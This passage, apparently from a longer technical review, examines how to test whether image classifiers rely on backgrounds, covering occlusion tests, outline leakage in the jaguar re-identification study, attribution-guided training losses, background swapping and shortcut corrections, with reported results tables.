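Even a perfect replacement can fail to show that the model uses a region, because another region may provide the same information. The muscle around the ventricle moves with every beat, so a model could estimate the ejection fraction from the blood-filled cavity, the muscle, or both. If it uses both, replacing only one might hardly change the estimate.

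*Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) shows this in a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For one digit, the network still classified more than half of the images correctly after the researchers removed either one of two units, but not after they removed both.

Image regions can be redundant too. Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, divided ImageNet photographs into the same 7 by 7 grid and searched for small regions that could keep 90% of a network's confidence by themselves. About 18% of the photographs had at least two such regions that shared no cells. Covering one of these regions would leave another that is sufficient, so a test that covers one region at a time could wrongly suggest that neither matters.

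Han and Kim acknowledge that a model could get the same information from the surrounding muscle. The coarse grid makes this harder to assess. Each cell is 16 pixels wide, and an adult's ventricle covers only about eight cells, so replacing the ventricle also removes some of the muscle around it. A change in the estimate could come partly from removing that muscle, and no change could mean that the remaining muscle was enough for the model to make the same estimate.

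This uncertainty matters most for the 62% of VideoMAE videos in which neither region changed the estimate. A simple further test would replace the ventricle and the highlighted cells together. If the estimate then changed much more than when a control region of the same size was replaced, either region alone had been enough to maintain the estimate. If it did not, the model probably used neither, or used the ventricle only in combination with some third region.

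### How the outline of a removed object gives information away

A finer grid would separate the ventricle from the muscle better, but the shape of the replaced area could then reveal the ejection fraction. When Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues gave a model the expert tracings as an extra input, its predictions explained about 97% of the variation in ejection fraction, compared with 80% for the video alone, because the correct answers had been calculated from those tracings. Cutting the ventricle out exactly along the tracings in the two traced frames would leave holes that contain the same information. The 7 by 7 grid hides most of this detail, although the size of the replaced area still indicates roughly how large the ventricle is.

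The same leak affects deletion tests of heatmaps. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network to classify small photographs using only black-and-white masks showing which pixels a heatmap had selected. The network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. They proposed filling each removed pixel with a noisy average of its neighbours, which makes the mask much harder to see. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found that the results still depended on the shape of the masks after this correction.

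In *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?*, Rueda-Toicen, Martin and colleagues (2026) measured how much an outline can distort a test of background use. They studied models that conservationists use to identify individual jaguars and track them across sightings. Every jaguar has a unique coat pattern, but a model could also match two photographs because they show the same riverbank.

The test set had 371 photographs from the Brazilian Pantanal. For each photograph, a model ranks the others by similarity, and it gets a high mean average precision (mAP) if photographs of the same jaguar come first. The researchers ran the test once with only the animal visible and once with only the background, and divided the scores:

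$$\text{BG/FG}=\frac{\text{mAP with only the background}}{\text{mAP with only the animal}}$$

A ratio above 1 means that the model identifies the jaguar better from a picture without the jaguar.

They made the background pictures in two ways. They either blacked out the animal, which leaves a jaguar-shaped hole, or had an image generator fill the area with jungle plants. In the second version, the filled area is slightly larger than the animal and has no inward curves, so its edge does not follow the animal's legs and tail. The table shows the results for some of the models.

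| Model | Score, animal only | Score, background with plants | Ratio with plants | Ratio with black hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiewID-MSv2 | 0.292 | 0.151 | 0.516 | 0.848 |
| MiewID-MSv2, fine-tuned | 0.472 | 0.148 | 0.314 | 0.348 |
| DINOv3-ViT | 0.296 | 0.228 | 0.768 | 1.020 |
| DINOv3-ViT, fine-tuned | 0.448 | 0.244 | 0.545 | 0.792 |
| DINOv3-ConvNeXt (pooled) | 0.208 | 0.191 | 0.920 | 1.355 |
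| EfficientNetV2-M | 0.199 | 0.206 | 1.034 | 1.009 |
| I-JEPA | 0.238 | 0.278 | 1.166 | 1.271 |

Of the 16 models that had not been fine-tuned on jaguars, 12 had a ratio of at least 1 with the black hole, but only 3 did with plants. For the other nine, the animal's silhouette made the background look at least as informative as the animal when it was not. The silhouette shows the animal's pose and how the photographer framed it, which may be similar in pictures from the same encounter. Across all 102 models in the study, the silhouette alone scored 37% as high as the animal on average, and 86% at most.

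The black hole distorted the ranking of the models much less, and both methods gave almost the same order (a rank correlation of 0.96). Either method would have worked for a researcher who only wanted to know which model uses the background most.

Pretraining on wildlife seems to help. MiewID-MSv2, trained on photographs of 49 species, has half the ratio of EfficientNetV2-M, which has the same architecture but was trained on ImageNet. The study covers only 31 jaguars in one region, so the figures may differ for other animals.

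The ratio can also fall without any change in how well a model recognises the background. Fine-tuning on cut-out jaguars lowered MiewID-MSv2's ratio from 0.516 to 0.314 because the model got better at recognising the animal, while its background score hardly changed. For DINOv3-ViT, the background score rose slightly while the ratio fell. Some other fine-tuned models got worse at recognising backgrounds, so it is better to report the animal and background scores than the ratio alone.

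The jaguar test also measures a different property from the ultrasound test. Replacing the ventricle tests whether a region is necessary for the prediction, while showing only the background tests whether the background is sufficient. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (2025) treats these as separate properties, and I-JEPA's results differ on the two. It scored 0.238 on the whole photograph, 0.278 with only the background and 0.238 with only the animal. The background was therefore more than sufficient to reach the model's usual score, but removing it did not lower that score.

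## Training with object masks: what a lower background share proves

If too much of a model's attribution falls on the background, a developer can add the outside share to the training objective, so that each step rewards the model for both the right label and a heatmap that falls on the object. This usually lowers the outside share, but the lower share is no longer independent evidence that the model relies less on the background, because the training optimized it directly.

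### The energy loss

Rao, Böhle and colleagues, in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared several ways of doing this in 2023. The group includes the researchers who built the disconnected grid of four photographs. Their training minimises

$$L=L_{\text{class}}+\lambda L_{\text{loc}},\qquad L_{\text{loc}}=-\frac{\sum_{p\in M}R^+(p)}{\sum_p R^+(p)}$$

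$L_{\text{class}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, $M$ is the area inside the object's bounding boxes, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the heatmap gets. $L_{\text{loc}}$, the energy loss, equals the outside share minus 1, so the two rise and fall together.

Suppose a model's heatmap has 60 units of positive attribution inside the box and 40 outside, and its classification loss is 0.30. The energy loss is −0.60, so with $\lambda=0.5$ the total loss, which training minimizes, is 0.30 − 0.30 = 0. A second model has 80 units inside and 20 outside but a classification loss of 0.35. Its total is lower, at 0.35 − 0.40 = −0.05, although it classifies slightly worse. With $\lambda=0.1$, the first model has the lower total, 0.24 compared with 0.27.

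Because the energy loss is a ratio, it can fall even if the background keeps all its attribution. Cutting the outside attribution from 40 units to 15 lowers the loss to −0.80, but so does raising the inside attribution from 60 to 160. The ratio in the jaguar study had the same weakness.

An older alternative, the L1 loss, compares the heatmap with the box pixel by pixel. This pushes the model to spread its attribution evenly over the box, including any grass or sky in it. The energy loss doesn't constrain where in the box the attribution falls. When Rao and colleagues checked with object masks, models trained with the energy loss had a larger share of their in-box attribution on the object itself than models trained with the L1 loss.

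### Few boxes and loose boxes

The main tests used Pascal VOC and COCO photographs. The best results came from B-cos networks, which are designed so that each pixel's contribution can be read directly from the network. On Pascal VOC, one B-cos network trained with the energy loss had 71.7% of its attribution inside the boxes and an F1 score (which is lowered by both missed and wrong labels) of 79.4%. An ordinary ResNet-50 with pixel-level heatmaps reached at most 55.8% inside the boxes, and its F1 score was then 69.0%.

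The method needs few annotations. With boxes on 25 training photographs, 1% of the total, the share of attribution inside the boxes rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score fell by 0.3. The boxes can also be loose when training uses the energy loss. Enlarging them by up to 50% made almost no difference with that loss, but made results with the L1 loss much worse.

Some models improved on both measures, but classification usually got slightly worse as the heatmaps moved onto the objects. Rao and colleagues point out that the test photographs have the same kinds of background as the training photographs, so a model that ignores the background loses a useful clue. That explanation is plausible, but the extra loss could also cause the drop by interfering with learning to classify.

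### Birds on the wrong background

A test with changed backgrounds is more informative. Rao and colleagues used a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird appears on its usual background, and gave the network bounding boxes for 1% of the images. They also reversed the task, so that the network had to name the background and the loss rewarded attribution outside the box. The table gives accuracy for B-cos networks.

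| Loss | Naming the bird: waterbirds on land | Naming the bird: all images | Naming the background: waterbirds on land | Naming the background: all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification only | 43.4% | 68.7% | 56.6% | 80.1% |
| With energy loss | 56.1% | 71.2% | 62.8% | 83.6% |
| With L1 loss | 51.1% | 69.5% | 58.8% | 82.2% |

In the training images, the labels "waterbird" and "water" always occur together, so the two tasks are identical until the heatmap loss is added. This is why 43.4% and 56.6% add up to 100%. Rewarding attribution on the bird raised the share of these waterbirds that the network assigned to the "waterbird" side from 43.4% to 56.1%, while rewarding attribution on the background lowered it to 37.2%.

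The network's answers moved in opposite directions depending on which region the loss rewarded, which is good evidence that the loss changed what the network used. But the change was modest, since the network's answer still matched the background 44% of the time when a waterbird stood on land.

### Fine-tuning transformers with masks

Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, in *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness*, had used a similar approach in 2022 to fine-tune finished vision transformers. They needed only 1,500 ImageNet photographs with object masks, three from each of 500 classes. With attribution $R$ scaled from 0 to 1 and $M$ equal to 1 on the object and 0 elsewhere, the heatmap part of their loss is

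$$2\,\text{MSE}\big(R\circ(1-M),\,0\big)+0.3\,\text{MSE}\big(R\circ M,\,1\big)$$

MSE is the mean squared error. The first term pushes background attribution towards 0, and the second pushes attribution on the object towards 1. The second term has a small weight so that the model can still concentrate on particular parts of the object. Another term rewards confidence in the label the model already predicts, which is meant to prevent a large drop in accuracy.

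The table gives the average change in accuracy over seven models, in percentage points.

| Test images | Hand-drawn masks | Automatic masks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | −0.8 | −0.5 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that often fool classifiers) | +5.8 | +6.1 |
| ObjectNet (varied backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints) | +5.0 | +5.0 |
| ImageNet-R (art, sculptures and similar) | +2.7 | +2.8 |
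| ImageNet-Sketch | +0.9 | +1.1 |

The gains are smallest for art and sketches, which often have a plain background or none. Chefer and colleagues consider this natural because the method targets backgrounds. In three of the models, ObjectNet accuracy rose by 5.6 points for classes without any fine-tuning images and 5.7 points for classes with them, so the models had not simply memorised those images.

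But ObjectNet changes more than the background, and the penalty on background attribution accounts for only part of the improvement. When the researchers removed this penalty, the ObjectNet accuracy of the transformer ViT-B still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 7.1 with the full method. Another transformer, DeiT-B, gained 1.6 points without the penalty and 4.5 with the full method. Some of the improvement may come from using more of the object, or from the confidence term.

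### Did the model change, or only the map?

An attribution map can change while the model's predictions stay the same. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* warns that a map can match the object perfectly even when the model relies on something outside it. A lower background share after training therefore does not prove that the model relies less on the background.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) tested this with small pictures of clothes pasted onto photographs. They planted one of three shortcuts: a coloured square in the corner, a type of background, or a colour cast over the whole picture. They then compared two ways of using the same object masks. One penalised heatmaps that did not match the mask, and the other used the mask to edit the training pictures, for example by showing only the clothes.

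The heatmap penalties raised the share of attribution on the object by up to 14 percentage points on average, but accuracy when the shortcut was no help rose by at most 1.6 points. Editing the pictures raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. The researchers chose the strength of each loss by its accuracy on those same test pictures, which inflates every method's results, so even the 1.6-point gain is probably an overestimate.

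They also measured reliance without a heatmap, by testing each model on pictures with only the object and pictures with only the shortcut:

$$\Phi=A_{\text{object}}-A_{\text{shortcut}}$$

A model that is 70% accurate on objects alone and 25% accurate on shortcuts alone has a $\Phi$ of 45 points. Training on clothes without a background increased both the models' accuracy and their reliance on the object.

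This approach worked less well for the colour cast, because a mask cannot remove a shortcut that also covers the object. Cutting out the clothes leaves the colour on them. The heatmap penalties were more competitive there, though their gains were small and inconsistent.

These results conflict with the Waterbirds test less than they seem to. In that test, too, the energy loss raised overall accuracy by only 2.5 points, with a larger gain in the hardest group. Dembinsky and colleagues used plain gradients and different penalties, so the energy loss might have done somewhat better on their pictures.

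In medical images, heatmaps can improve without a clear improvement in faithfulness. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour. They added a loss, which used no masks, to make the Grad-CAM map move with the image when they flipped or cropped it. The share of attribution outside the tumour fell from 89% to 82%.

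They then tested whether the highlighted pixels affected the output. The new network did better when they restored pixels to a blank image, highest-scoring first (0.78 against 0.73, higher is better). The old network did better when they deleted pixels in the same order (0.36 against 0.41, lower is better), and the two tied on a third test. Tumour type in this dataset can be partly predicted from the rest of the scan, so accuracy of about 94% does not show that either network relies on the tumour.

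### A second attribution method and two controls

If training improves only the kind of heatmap that it optimises, a different attribution method might reveal this. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Not to Learn*, included such a check. They divided each image into 50 regions and searched for a small set $S$ that supports the model's prediction, using the score

$$F(S)=p(y\mid S\text{ visible})+1-p(y\mid S\text{ hidden})$$

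Here $p(y)$ is the model's confidence in the correct label. If that confidence is 0.7 with only $S$ visible and 0.4 with $S$ hidden, the score is 0.7 + (1 − 0.4) = 1.3. When the most important region lies outside the object mask, training lowers its score. A second penalty limits what later regions outside the mask can add.

Lowering this score requires making the model less confident when it sees only a piece of background and more confident when that piece is missing. So the method also trains the model's outputs on partly hidden images, although Chen and colleagues present it as a constraint on attribution.

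They fine-tuned three models with masks and scored them by the pointing game, using two kinds of attribution not used in training. The score improved in five of six comparisons. For ResNet-101, it rose from 40.3% to 46.0% with RISE and from 37.9% to 48.9% with Grad-CAM. For CLIP, it rose by 1.3 points with RISE and fell by 0.7 points with a gradient method. The improvement therefore extends beyond the heatmaps used in training, but for CLIP it is negligible.

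The study's two controls used the same masks without an attribution loss. One sometimes replaced the background with a plain colour, and the other pasted objects onto backgrounds from other photographs. The table gives accuracy on ordinary test photographs.

| Photographs | Model | Plain fine-tuning | Background removed | Background swapped | Attribution loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency-Bench | CLIP | 61.6% | 64.4% | 64.8% | 65.4% |
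| Saliency-Bench | ViT | 53.8% | 57.5% | 58.8% | 58.1% |
| Saliency-Bench | ResNet-101 | 41.2% | 56.3% | 55.9% | 55.9% |
| ImageNet-S | CLIP | 79.1% | 80.1% | 80.6% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet-S | ViT | 79.1% | 76.9% | 74.9% | 79.4% |
| ImageNet-S | ResNet-101 | 70.3% | 70.8% | 69.1% | 73.1% |

Over all six rows, the attribution loss averages 68.6%, ahead of removal at 67.6% and swapping at 67.4%. Its lead comes almost entirely from ImageNet-S. On Saliency-Bench, the attribution loss and swapping backgrounds both average 59.8%, compared with 52.2% for plain fine-tuning, so using the masks to swap backgrounds achieved the whole gain without the attribution loss.

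Accuracy on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of whether a model relies on the background, and Chen and colleagues did not test on changed backgrounds. They state that agreement between a heatmap and a mask does not prove that the model causally relies on the object.

In another experiment, they trained an AI agent to tap the right button in phone screenshots, with the button's box as the mask. Rewarding correct taps raised the success rate from 84.6% to 87.7%, while the pointing-game score fell from 0.82 to 0.77. Each figure comes from a single training run, but better performance evidently does not require better agreement with the mask.

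### Swapping backgrounds instead

Background swapping uses masks to change the training images and needs no heatmap. In the version by Roder and Schweighofer, a small network first learns to separate object from background. A second program fills the hole the object leaves, and training then combines each object with backgrounds from randomly chosen classes. If waterbirds appear on land as often as on water, the background no longer predicts the label, so using it would help the classifier little.

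When the original training images had no mismatched birds, swapping raised accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background from 33.4% to 92.2%. Training with the energy loss reached 56.1% under the same condition. The gap of 36 percentage points is very large, although the comparison is not controlled. The networks differed, and swapping used rough outlines for about 5% of the images, while the energy loss used boxes for 1%.

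The gains varied between datasets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 9.5% to 87.2% on a new set of synthetic vehicle pictures. It rose from 51.3% to 64.3% on the hardest version of the Spawrious dog pictures, but did not improve on the easiest (89.1% and 88.9%). None of these datasets consists of ordinary photographs, and the pasted birds in Waterbirds probably suit a method that trains on pasted objects.

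Roder and Schweighofer found that outlines should be too large rather than too small, because slightly oversized ones did little harm, while ones that cut off parts of the bird lowered accuracy sharply. The quality of the filling mattered less. Using each image's average colour lowered worst-group accuracy by only about 2 points compared with a generated background.

Swapping backgrounds also removes useful links, such as the one between riders and bicycles. The energy loss discourages the model from using the same evidence, so with either method someone has to decide beforehand which objects belong inside the mask.

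### Corrections for shortcuts that masks miss

Many shortcuts are not in the background. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared five corrections that use no object masks. They deliberately made the task hard by limiting most training sets to 800 images, with only eight in each group that broke the link between shortcut and label.

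Four of the methods need to know which images contain the shortcut. DFR retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each group, and Group DRO gives more weight to groups with high losses. P-ClArC removes the shortcut's direction from the network's internal features, while RR-ClArC penalises sensitivity to that direction.

The fifth, CFKD, edits images until the model's prediction changes. If an edit strengthens a watermark and the prediction changes to "smiling", a teacher notes that the person is still not smiling, and CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label.

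The table gives accuracy averaged over the groups, with correct group labels. Guessing would give 50%.

| Shortcut | Uncorrected | DFR | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background brightness | 51.1% | 52.1% | 61.3% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Watermark on faces | 51.3% | 57.5% | 56.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Colour of tissue slides | 55.3% | 63.2% | 72.6% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
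| Size of ovarian follicles | 72.5% | 82.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

CFKD came first on six of the nine datasets. It did not help on a second version of the tissue slides, where DFR did best. DFR was at a disadvantage in most of the tests because it had only 32 images for retraining, and the network already classified nearly all of them correctly.

CFKD's lead should also be treated with some caution. Bender helped to develop the method, and the teacher in these experiments was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have. In practice, an expert would have to act as the teacher and judge about 4,000 edited images for a dataset of 1,000.

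For the other four methods, labelling the groups takes the most work. Delzer and Bender tried to automate this with SpRAy, which groups similar heatmaps, but got usable labels for only five of the nine datasets. In one face dataset, SpRAy put 30 people who weren't smiling in the group with a strong watermark, but only 6 of them belonged there. Even with correct labels, choosing settings was unreliable because the validation sets usually had just two images from each rare group.

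The study did not test the energy loss or background swapping, so its results don't show how either compares with these methods. Masks would not have helped much with slide colour or follicle size, since neither is in the background.

### Tests for a claim of reduced reliance

A claim that training reduced reliance on the background should rest on the model's outputs. The basic test is to move the same objects to new backgrounds and compare how far the model's scores drop before and after training. Suppose moving a cow from a field to a beach lowers the model's cow score from 0.90 to 0.50 before training, and from 0.88 to 0.80 afterwards. The smaller drop, 0.08 instead of 0.40, is direct evidence of lower reliance. If the score instead fell from 0.88 to 0.49 after training, reliance would have hardly changed, even if the share of attribution outside the object had halved.

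The test needs a control for the effects of editing the image, such as pasting each cow back onto its own field, or replacing an equal area elsewhere as in the heart ultrasound study. The new backgrounds should not come from the training images, especially if the model was trained on swapped backgrounds. Developers should also report accuracy on the object alone and on the background alone, not just the difference or ratio between them.

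To show that an attribution loss caused the improvement, researchers should train another model on the same masks without that loss, and repeat both runs from several random initializations. They should choose the loss's weight using separate images, not the final test set. A lower share of attribution outside the object, measured with an attribution method not used in training, is useful supporting evidence, but it cannot replace testing on new backgrounds.
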